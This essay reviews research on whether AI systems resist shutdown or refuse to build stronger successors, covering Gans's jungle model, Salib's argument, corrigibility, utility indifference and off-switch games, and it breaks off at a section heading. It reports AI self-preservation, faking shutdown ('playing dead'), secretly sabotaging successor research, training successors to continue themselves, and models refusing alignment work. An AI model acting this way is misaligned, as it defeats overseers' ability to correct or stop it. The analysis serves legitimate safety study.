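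Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If its objective includes a penalty equivalent to 0.05 points per recount, it stops after the second. Without a penalty, it never has a reason to stop. LeCun's reply therefore works if designers include some penalty for continuing, or if the system isn't a strict maximiser.

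Copies also affect what a target has reason to protect. Bostrom notes that software agents can easily duplicate themselves, so the survival of one particular copy may matter little to them, while keeping their final goals matters more. Such a target might let the overseer shut down one copy but resist any change to its goals. An overseer that saw it accept the shutdown could mistake it for a corrigible system.

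Gunter and colleagues describe another way to be fooled, "playing dead", in which the agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can later leave. They prove that if every near-optimal agent shuts down in one environment, near-optimal agents in a sufficiently similar environment also shut down, provided they don't play dead. Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can produce an agent that never shuts down.

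Under this argument, the overseer has a motive to disable other systems for its own ends only if it meets the same conditions. An overseer with one short task and no model of its own shutdown may never acquire that motive, and some researchers propose designs meant to remove the reason to resist shutdown. But an overseer that has to outwit a capable target probably needs to plan ahead, which makes these conditions harder to avoid.

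### Could have these goals, or very likely would

*AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into the claim that a generic AI design could end up with the drives he describes and the claim that it very likely would. It finds that his paper provides strong evidence for the first. That may be enough to make people wary of a powerful overseer, because even a 5% chance that it disables its operators is alarming. But predicting that a stronger AI will shut down a weaker one requires the drives to be likely.

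Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to end up maximising expected utility, and his argument rests partly on economics. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, spending money without ending up better off. Others can exploit inconsistent preferences like these, so Omohundro expects the AI to remove any inconsistencies from its own.

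The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that this kind of argument fails to show that advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser. Bostrom had similarly conceded that an agent loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. If the coffee robot isn't a strict maximiser, it might ignore a gain of one percentage point.

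In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds biases, including ones towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's existing desires. Both are relevant to shutdown, since disabling an off switch leaves less to chance and prevents people from using shutdown to change the agent's goals. But a bias can be small. If 55% of random goals favoured disabling a rival and 45% did not, the bias would be a poor basis for predicting what any particular AI will do.

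Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, set out in 2019 to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, he writes that both sides in the Facebook debate missed the central question, which was the probability that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and their beliefs about the agent's possible objectives.

A simple example shows why that probability could be high. Suppose an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, there is a 90% chance that staying on is best for that goal.

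That count applies to an agent that always picks the best option. According to Gunter and colleagues, Turner's early work studied optimal agents as an approximation of highly capable future systems, and a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli covered a broader range of agents. They think it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build near-optimal agents for real-world goals. The count also depends on all ten outcomes being equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Developers don't choose goals at random, and if they succeed in training systems to accept shutdown, the count is of little use for predicting what those systems will do. It becomes more relevant if developers fail in ways they can't predict.

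Defenders of the argument reply that it doesn't depend on strange goals or a survival instinct. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI won't drive the robot under a truck, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. An AI that is useful in the physical world needs to avoid such accidents, and the same planning would lead it to avoid being switched off unless its training or design prevented that. Omohundro's original claim also allowed for this exception, since it covered only drives that designers hadn't counteracted.

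LeCun doubted that such reasons would have much force, arguing that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. His evidence was that non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others. The comparison is weak evidence about AI, because an orangutan may gain little from dominance and doesn't plan years ahead. But it suggests that a system can behave intelligently without pursuing every subgoal that might help it.

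These criticisms make the argument less useful for predicting how a particular AI will behave. But a capable planner with an open-ended goal and an easy way to resist would still have a motive to do so, and this is the sort of system people would most want a second AI to stop.

### When the overseer wins

Most arguments about loss of control concern people and a single AI. Bengio notes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that understanding and controlling the environment is an instrumental goal that arises naturally and could endanger other entities. Those entities could include the target and the overseer's operators. An overseer that disables a target because the target might get in its way has the same reason to disable a person who can switch the overseer off. Bostrom says in a footnote that human beings might be potential threats.

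If the overseer succeeds, people depend on a system that has just stopped an AI they couldn't stop themselves. It may still have all the access it needed to do this, and it may be harder to correct than the target was. Bengio warns that a large difference in power between an AI and humans may amplify even a slight misalignment.

Suppose people have a 5% chance of losing control of the target, and the overseer would stop it in four out of five such cases. That cuts the risk to 1%. But if they also have a 3% chance of losing control of the overseer, the total risk is about 4%, only one percentage point lower than without it. If that chance is 5%, the total is about 6%, and they would have been safer without the overseer. Even at 3%, adding the overseer could be a mistake, because a more capable system can do more damage if it goes wrong.

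This calculation applies better to a powerful overseer with broad access than to a narrow tool that approves or refuses other agents' requests. Such a tool may have no long-term goal and no way to resist its operators. If so, the chance of losing control of it is close to zero.

Gunter and colleagues argue that an AI that seeks power but doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would switch it off as soon as they noticed. If this is right, whether an overseer lets people shut it down may matter more than how reliably it can shut down other AIs. An overseer that accepts shutdown but sometimes fails to stop its target could be safer than one that always succeeds but that nobody can switch off.

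## The view that an AI would refuse to create a stronger AI

If a stronger AI endangers people because it can take what they have and keep them from switching it off, it should endanger weaker AIs for the same reasons. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that an intelligent enough AI would realise this and choose not to switch on an AI that could overpower it. If he is right, an AI would not build an overseer that can shut down any other AI, though people still might.

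Gans uses Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up turning the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. The AI would need enormous power to do this, and Gans asks how it would get that power.

### The jungle economy

Gans adapts a model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein called the jungle, in which an agent can take everything from any weaker agent, whereas economists usually study people who trade for what they want. Each human has some resources and a strength between 0 and 1. Taking things uses up no resources, and the weak can't band together against the strong. The economy is in equilibrium when nobody would gain by taking more from someone weaker.

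Gans adds one AI, which starts with no resources. Under his Proposition 1, if the AI is stronger than every human and more resources would always help it make more paperclips, the AI takes everything in the only equilibrium.

The second condition could hold even though paperclips are made of metal and the AI has no immediate use for a forest. The AI could spend some resources on finding ways to make paperclips from other materials, and it would keep doing so as long as one more unit spent on research gave it more than one extra unit of usable material.

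Proposition 1 assumes that the AI is already the strongest agent. Proposition 2 is about whether it would choose to become the strongest when power costs something. If a human of strength *s* owns *f*(*s*) and reaching strength *y* costs the AI *c*(*y*), the AI ends up with everything owned by people weaker than *y*, minus the cost:

∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

The AI goes all the way to *y* = 1 if *f*(*s*) is greater than *c*′(*s*) at every strength, which means that each further person it overpowers owns more than the extra power costs. (Gans also lists a second condition, but whenever that one holds, this one does too.)

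For example, suppose ten people own 10 units of resources each. The AI starts with none, so it must get the first person's resources without using any, perhaps by persuasion. If overpowering each further person takes 4 units, the AI gains 6 each time and ends up with everything. If it instead takes 3 units for the second person, 6 for the third, 9 for the fourth and so on, the AI stops after the fourth, because overpowering the fifth would take 12 units and bring in only 10.

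### Why the paperclip AI holds back

So far, the AI simply buys power. Gans then makes two assumptions about how it would become more powerful. Under A1, an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals. Under A2, gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. His reason is the usual economic case for specialisation, that a worker with one narrow task does it better than a generalist.

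Switching on a specialist can create what Gans calls a control problem. This happens when three conditions hold:

1. The new AI and the agent that switches it on have different interests.
2. The new AI wants more resources than its maker and everyone weaker than its maker hold between them.
3. The new AI has more power than its maker.

The maker then loses everything it has. The conditions don't require the maker to be human, although Bostrom and others worry about a human one. A paperclip AI that switches on a power-seeking AI is in the same position as a person who switches on a paperclip AI.

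This implies Proposition 3, that under A1 and A2 an AI that doesn't specialise in gaining power will never switch on one that does. The paperclip AI has no power of its own, so the power-seeking AI can take all its resources and will use them to gain more power. Requiring the power-seeking AI to hand over whatever it doesn't need makes no difference, because it always needs more. The paperclip AI would make no paperclips if it switched on the power-seeking AI, so it does better to leave it off.

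The paperclip AI can still use AIs that specialize in research. A research AI gains no power, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it, and by Proposition 3 the research AI won't switch on a power-seeking AI either. Gans counts turning wood into metal as research, and tearing down buildings for their metal as gaining power. In practice, the line may be hard to draw, because a research AI that finds a flaw in the world's computer security has done research and also gained some power.

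The following numbers are invented. The paperclip AI has 10 units of metal, each of which makes 100 paperclips, and there are another 90 units in the world. A research AI uses up 2 units and doubles the number of paperclips each unit makes.

| The paperclip AI's choice | Metal it can use | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 10 units | 1,000 |
| Switch on a research AI | 8 units, at double the yield | 1,600 |
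| Switch on a power-seeking AI, which keeps everything | None | 0 |
| Switch on a power-seeking AI, which hands everything over | 100 units | 10,000 |

Gans rules out the last row, so the paperclip AI chooses the research AI. But if it thought there was a 20% chance of the last row, switching on the power-seeking AI would be worth 2,000 paperclips on average, and it would choose that instead. The AI therefore refuses only if it is quite sure of betrayal, and the more it could gain, the surer it has to be.

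### Who would build the overseer?

Being shut down is as bad for the paperclip AI as losing its metal, since it makes no more paperclips either way. So an AI that expects a stronger successor to switch it off or take its resources has a reason not to build that successor. An overseer that could stop any AI could also stop the AI that built it.

The paperclip AI would avoid switching on an AI that has power, meaning the ability to take things by force. It would switch on a research AI far more intelligent than itself, provided the research AI couldn't take anything. Gans's argument therefore implies that an AI would be careful about what access it gave to a more capable one, but not that there is a limit on how capable AI systems will become.

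Gans concludes that AIs would remain powerless and would get resources only through voluntary trade, which can't make people worse off. This conclusion holds only if people don't build power-seeking AIs themselves. Proposition 3 is about what AIs do, so it doesn't rule out harm from an overseer that people have built and given the power to disable other systems.

An AI also has less reason to refuse if it already expects to be shut down, because it has little to lose by creating a dangerous ally. If people are about to shut down the paperclip AI in the table and it has only a 5% chance of surviving, the research option is worth 80 paperclips on average. Creating a power-seeking AI that has a 1% chance of rescuing it and handing over all the metal is worth 100.

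### Salib's broader argument

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He praises Gans's paper but questions its assumptions that an AI can improve only by creating narrower, power-seeking AIs and that it can't solve the alignment problem, which is how to give a new AI the goals its maker wants it to have. Salib thinks most AIs would have reason to fear a stronger successor even if that successor were a general system trained on the same objective.

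He imagines an AI whose training rewarded it for making paperclips, but which came to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but it uses up metal that the first AI wanted bent.

Researchers call this kind of mistake goal misgeneralisation, and they have produced it in a simple game. They rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI did well by picking up every key it could. They then gave it twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the AI still collected all of them before opening the last chest.

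Salib thinks that whether an AI would refuse to build a stronger one depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognize the danger, improve AI and align what it builds. He expects it to recognize the danger first, because most people can follow the argument, while few can improve on the best existing AI and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would refuse to build a stronger successor until it had worked out how to align one. Salib therefore predicted that progress would pause at roughly human-level AI, "at least if AIs have their way".

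He also considers the other orders in which AIs could gain these abilities. If AIs learned to align their successors before they could improve them, nothing would stop them from building stronger AIs. But alignment would then have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too.

The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* draws a stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. It argues that if misaligned AIs can't solve alignment, rapid self-improvement is impossible, because no capable agent would willingly create a stronger one that might not share its goals. But humans are capable agents, and some are trying to build AIs that would be stronger than them and might not share their goals.

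Salib thinks AIs might also try to stop people from building stronger systems, for instance by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. AIs would have a motive that people lack, because developers tend to stop running an old model once they have a better one. An AI with this motive would be a poor choice to help build an overseer, because it might secretly make the overseer worse, and its developers might not find out until they needed the overseer to work.

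### Could an AI make a successor it trusts?

Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could get around Proposition 3 by changing the power-seeking AI's goal to supplying it with metal. The power-seeking AI could never be certain that its job was finished, so it would keep running in case its maker needed more metal, and it would keep gathering power in case the job required it. All this would use up metal that could have become paperclips.

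This is a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the paperclip AI would lose everything. With the payoffs in the table, it gains if the power-seeking AI hands over more than 16 of the 100 units.

An AI might try to copy its own goal into its successor, but Salib argues that the result depends on the goal. If the goal is for there to be more paperclips, whoever makes them, the successor would help to achieve it. If each AI instead wants to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, the two would compete for the same metal. Salib expects goals of this second kind to be common, because training normally rewards an AI for what it does and not for what others do.

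An AI could also run many exact copies of itself, which need no further training and so can't pick up new goals that way. Salib warns that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. This risk seems a weaker deterrent than the certainty of losing everything to a successor.

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes mathematical results about when an idealised agent keeps its goals as it modifies itself, and work on how an agent could justify trusting a successor too complex for it to simulate. Nobody yet knows whether such guarantees could hold for systems built on language models, which may go through many rounds of revision.

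The forum post *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* points out that AIs would be strongly motivated to solve the alignment problem, and to keep it solved as their successors grew smarter. If they succeeded, they would no longer be reluctant to build stronger AIs, and people would face AIs that could safely do so for the AIs' own purposes.

Gans's main objection to his own argument is that an AI might become more powerful by changing itself, without creating a separate agent. If it could do this and stay committed to its original goal, A1 would be false. Proposition 2 would then apply again, and under its conditions the AI would take everything. He writes that his paper can't settle whether an AI could change itself in this way.

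Salib answered a similar objection on the AI Alignment Forum. He argued that an AI that edits its own code could lose its goals just as easily as one that builds a successor, and that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals. He allowed that an AI might be able to predict such a change just before it happened and stop in time, but he wasn't sure.

Salib's argument is less convincing for an AI that would improve itself only by running faster, because better hardware needn't change its weights. He replies that the AI might have to build something as large as a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that thinking much faster could itself change its priorities. But an AI that rented more of the existing chips wouldn't need a factory, and it is hard to see why speed alone would weaken its goal of making paperclips.

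Defenders of the usual view think such obstacles will eventually be overcome. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Gans and Salib use the same idea, instrumental convergence, to explain why a successor would be dangerous to its maker, so the two sides disagree mostly about whether an AI could trust what it built.

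### An AI that doesn't mind being replaced

Salib concedes that an AI might readily accept being replaced by a stronger system that fully shared its highest priorities. For example, an agent whose only goal is to get invoices paid might accept a stronger replacement with the same goal.

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) suggests that a language model's attitude to being replaced can depend on what it takes itself to be. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, after removing any that expressed a preference. They then described a plan to shut down the model's deployment and give its work to an identical deployment. Models trained to identify with their objective approved the plan 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models and 11% for models trained to identify with a single running process.

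These were answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so they may not predict what a model would do if it could prevent its replacement. But they weaken the assumption that every AI would see an identical successor as a threat.

### Orders and competition

Gans's paperclip AI decides for itself what to build, but a model used by an AI company usually follows instructions. If it refuses to help build its successor, the company can retrain it, use another model or have people do the work.

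Competition makes refusal less useful too. An AI may see that a stronger system would be dangerous and still help to build one, because it expects a rival to do so anyway and would prefer the strongest system to share at least some of its goals. People already reason like this. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting on AI safety where one framing of the race was a sort of Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody let AI systems start improving themselves, but each company or country does better by going ahead. Some attendees disputed the comparison.

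Salib suspects that the race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side is content to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. He thinks AIs might manage this better than people because they could show one another their code and predict the choices of exact copies of themselves, and because at first only a few AIs might need to agree. But an agreement among AIs would achieve little if even one AI or human team went on to build a stronger system.

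### AI systems that help build their successors

AI systems already do some of the work of creating stronger AI. According to Hao and Ho, models increasingly generate training data for their successors, evaluate versions of them and steer training runs. Conitzer thinks AI already greatly speeds up the creation of new models, although people still have to carry out some steps.

He also tried a small experiment as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could, and it did so from a single prompt that gave no real detail. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried many kinds of changes, apparently with some success. Because an ordinary user gets little computing power, the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it and so posed no threat to it.

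*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a growing role for AI in research doesn't by itself show that AI systems can keep improving themselves with little human direction. But for Salib's argument, it matters that models help with the research at all. In 2024 he wrote that GPT-4 could readily explain why a stronger AI might threaten a weaker one, but didn't yet seem very good at machine learning research. Models have since become much better at that research, and no one has solved alignment. If they had the kind of goals he describes, he would expect them to start holding back at roughly this point.

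The UK AI Security Institute came close to testing this view. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They asked each one to help monitor, change or improve an AI model, sometimes the assistant itself. They found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but all the flagged runs that people reviewed were false alarms.

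Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help. Overall, they refused just as often when the model under study was a different one, which is not what we would expect if they were protecting themselves. The purpose of the research mattered much more. For example, they were more willing to help improve a model's mathematics than to help reduce its tendency to preserve itself. Some refusals did concern the assistant's own training, but the assistant explained them by saying that people should approve and oversee such work.

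This is some evidence against a widespread fear of being replaced, but it isn't conclusive. Souly and colleagues note that an assistant could expect even a different model to take its place. They also warn that models can often distinguish these scenarios from ordinary use, and that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

Hao and Ho told each of their models that it had developed a much more capable successor on its operator's instructions, and that it would be retired once the successor was running. The model then had to choose whom the successor would serve. The original models made the successor follow the operator 96% of the time. Models that had learned to identify with their model family, their objective or their preferences trained it to be a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time.

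The models could not refuse to create the successor, because it already existed in the scenario. Still, the result suggests that an AI with a stake in its successor might agree to build it and then try to shape it, a possibility that Gans's model leaves out. People could find this harder to notice than a refusal.

None of this work tests Gans's or Salib's argument if the models lack the goals it assumes. The argument is about an AI with a long-term goal that refuses to build a stronger system because its goal would then be achieved less fully. A model with no such goal would help build its successor even if the argument were correct. To test the argument, researchers would need a model they knew had a long-term goal, and they would have to let it choose whether to build a stronger system with a different goal.

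## The view that shutdown depends on the target's goals

Omohundro's chess robot and Gans's paperclip AI both have goals that they would be less able to achieve if someone switched them off. Some researchers treat this as a design fault. In their view, the overseer's strength matters less than the target's goals. A trainee with a stop button can halt a target that accepts shutdown, however capable the target is. If the target doesn't accept shutdown, even a stronger overseer has to catch it and any copies it has made.

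This view applies only to targets that understand their off switch and can interfere with it. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts them with MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program whose shutdown depends only on what people want.

### What a corrigible target has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four requirements for a corrigible system:

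1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or changes itself.

The fourth requirement matters because an agent can delegate. If the invoice agent starts ten helpers and an overseer AI then shuts it down, the agent may stop without resisting while the helpers keep running. A corrigible agent would therefore build other agents only if they were corrigible too, which Nayebi (2026) calls "corrigible progeny". The requirement also applies to replacement, so an AI that accepted its own retirement but trained its successor to ignore shutdown commands would not be corrigible.

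These requirements mention programmers but not overseer AIs. A target that obeyed any AI that told it to stop would be easy to sabotage, so its designers would have to give the overseer authority over it and give the target some way to recognise a genuine order.

To make a system corrigible, Soares and colleagues would rather build it with no reason to resist than penalise it for lying or for blocking its off switch. They think penalties would mostly encourage the system to look for forms of interference that the penalties don't cover. They compare using penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

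### Making shutdown worth as much as carrying on

Soares and colleagues study a simple model in which an agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent scores points for its normal work if they don't press the button, and for shutting down if they do. The difficulty is deciding how many points a shutdown should earn.

Suppose that normal work is worth 10 points and that there is a 50% chance of someone pressing the button. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can give up 1 point of normal work to change the chance of a press to 10% or 90%. These invented numbers give the following average scores:

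| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely (10%) | Make a press likely (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent tries to prevent shutdown if it gets too little reward for shutting down, and tries to cause shutdown if it gets too much. The second could be worse, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might do something harmful so that people press it.

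Getting the balance right once isn't enough, because the value of carrying on can change. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery would lose more by shutting down. Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting the points for shutdown to match what the agent expects from carrying on. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any of its normal work merely to make a press more or less likely.

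But this agent fails the requirement about subsystems. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. It would lose points if the machinery kept running after a shutdown, but the adjustment would make up for the loss.

The adjustment also gives the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent will score 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points on average. It then builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points if it isn't shut down. The adjustment gives it the same 10 points if it is shut down, so building the arm raises its expected score from 5 points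 to 10.

Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machinery, but it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so the agent takes bad gambles. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a later design and claims that it meets six such requirements, including a ban on subagents that nobody can shut down. The claim depends on physical design measures, several technical conditions, and surroundings that happen to suit the agent's incentives. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt concluded that no algorithm developed by then satisfied all the criteria of Soares and colleagues. But they found that a related method, causal indifference, gives an agent a reason to stay ready for shutdown orders and to avoid building incorrigible subagents.

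An agent must put some effort into keeping its subsystems easy to stop, or it will build machinery that keeps running after the shutdown button is pressed. But if this requirement overrides everything else, the agent may spend all its time repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

It can also be hard to say what shutting down would involve. If an agent operating a crane stops suddenly, it could hurt the people below, but if it first takes down the half-finished building, it has to keep running for days. An overseer AI that can only end a process might do harm even when the target cooperates fully.

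### An agent that waits for permission

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that uncertainty could make an agent accept shutdown. Their model, the off-switch game, has an agent that can act, switch itself off or wait for a human to decide. The agent and the human get the same payoff from the action, but only the human knows what that payoff is.

For example, suppose the invoice agent estimates a 70% chance that renewing the subscription is worth 10 to the company and a 30% chance that it costs the company 20. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a manager who always judges correctly, the manager will approve a good renewal and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 7 on average. The agent defers only because the manager has information it lacks, not out of obedience.

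If the manager makes mistakes, waiting is worth less. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out when an agent should still defer. They describe its belief about the action's value as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where a larger σ means more uncertainty. A third number, β, measures how error-prone the human is. When β is 1, the human wrongly approves an action that does 1 unit of harm about 27% of the time. When β is 0.5, this falls to about 12%. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent defers only if

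|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

Suppose an agent has μ = 3 and σ = 2. It expects the action to do good, but sees about a 7% chance that it does harm. If β is 1, the limit is 4/2 = 2. The mean is above that, so the agent acts without waiting. If β is 0.5, the limit is 4/1 = 4, and the same agent waits. (With a mean of −3 and β at 1, it would switch itself off without asking anyone.)

Agrawal and colleagues have a human overseer in mind, but the formula would work the same way for an overseer AI. If a person has a β of 1 and an overseer AI has a β of 0.5, the target in this example would defer to the AI but not to the person. Capability would then help the overseer by improving its judgement, whereas LeCun expected his defender to win by force. The overseer wouldn't need to be more capable than the target in general, as long as it could tell good actions from bad ones in the case at hand.

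This works only if the overseer AI and the target share values. In the game, whatever is good for the human is good for the agent. Suppose instead that the overseer wants to free up computers and the target wants to get invoices paid. Even if the overseer judges perfectly which actions free up computers, the target learns nothing about which ones get invoices paid, so it has no reason to wait. And if the overseer's values differ from people's, people may not want the target to defer to it either.

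An agent also defers less as it learns. If the agent in the example gathers more evidence and σ falls from 2 to 1.5, the limit at β = 0.5 drops to 2.25 and the agent stops waiting. This does little harm if the agent has become confident of something true. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent that learns people's values may ignore a shutdown command if its model of what they could value is wrong. Carey points out that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, including cases where that model is wrong.

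Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would try to find out. But people's protests would not stop it from drugging them, because nothing it could learn would change what it is trying to maximise. It would therefore resist being switched off despite its uncertainty.

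### Agents that defer alone but not together

An overseer AI would often have several targets, and testing each one separately may not be enough. Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to multiple agents and find that agents that would defer on their own may not defer when they work together.

Deference carries over if the agents' contributions simply add up. An agent that handles invoices and one that books flights have little effect on each other's results, so each can decide whether to wait as if the other weren't there. Even a small interaction can change this. Suppose each agent has σ = 1 and β is 1, so the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits if it is alone, because 0.4 is below the limit. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 whenever the other agent acts, so it no longer waits.

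Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that each control an advertising campaign. A marketing manager can stop either campaign, but each agent can also launch its own without asking. If both run, the company splits its budget 40/60 between them. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Since 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off.

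When both agents are present, neither waits. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign ensures that at least part of the budget goes to one it believes in. If both agents wait, they expect payoffs of 0.39 and 0.40. But the first agent can get 0.41 by launching while the second waits, and the second then does better to launch as well. When both launch, they expect −0.10 and 0.10, so both would have been better off if both had waited.

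This happens because the first agent's decision depends on how much its campaign changes the result when the other campaign is already running. That change is 0.4 times the value of its own campaign minus 0.4 times the value of the other. It has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of only 0.32, which gives a threshold of 0.16. Since the mean is above the threshold, the agent is now confident enough about the effect of launching to do so without asking.

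Agrawal and colleagues report that deference broke down under many ways of combining payoffs and call this the norm, although they left most of the supporting plots for a longer version of the paper. Their agents decide at the same moment and can't talk to each other. The researchers note that communication could help agents agree to wait, but would also let them mislead one another. The result is a reason for an overseer AI in charge of a hundred agents to test them in the groups they will work in.

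### Why a useful agent may care about its off switch

Thornley approaches the problem through the agent's preferences. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why these requirements conflict.

According to the first, an agent that prefers what happens when nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one. This relies on fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, such as that the agent's preferences aren't circular, and on the assumption that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

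This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the next theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to a short run with three. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or left alone.

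The last theorem concerns patience, which can make an agent both more useful and harder to stop. A useful agent should be willing to forgo learning 50 facts today to learn 101 tomorrow. But an agent that patient would also forgo learning 50 facts today, and use the time and computing power to protect itself, if a shutdown would otherwise keep it from learning 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent would sacrifice more to avoid shutdown.

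Thornley thinks that training the agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button can be only part of a solution. An agent trained not to block the button might learn to avoid only that method and still use persuasion, threats or decoy buttons. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent when it sees an unusually good opportunity.

Thornley sees more promise in dropping the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. Someone may be unable to rank a week in the mountains against a week by the sea. If they were exactly indifferent, a €10 discount on the mountains would make them choose the mountains, but often it doesn't. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. He proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of equal length. The fact-finder would then prefer five facts to four when the runs were equally long, but would have no preference between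 any short run and any long one. It would therefore work hard while it ran but have no motive to run for longer.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in a simple game. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded them for collecting coins efficiently whatever the game's length, and for choosing between lengths at random. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

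Thorstad's main objection is that an agent that picks the game's length at random collects fewer coins. If the short game offers one coin and the long game offers ten, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets ten, but the random agent averages 5.5. The loss grows with the number of coins in the long game, and Thorstad shows that it has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The random agent also still prolongs its run half the time. The training removes a motive for resisting shutdown, but the agent may still do things that happen to delay it.

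Thorstad also thinks the first theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked. The request may be evidence that something is about to go wrong. Thornley argues that developers will struggle to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that this falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

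Thorstad's point holds for an agent that cares what people want. Much of the disagreement between the two is about whether developers can reliably build such an agent. His reply is harder to apply when the request comes from an overseer AI. A request from a trusted overseer is evidence of danger, but one from a rival company's AI may only show that the rival wants the target gone.

### Agents that want to be switched off

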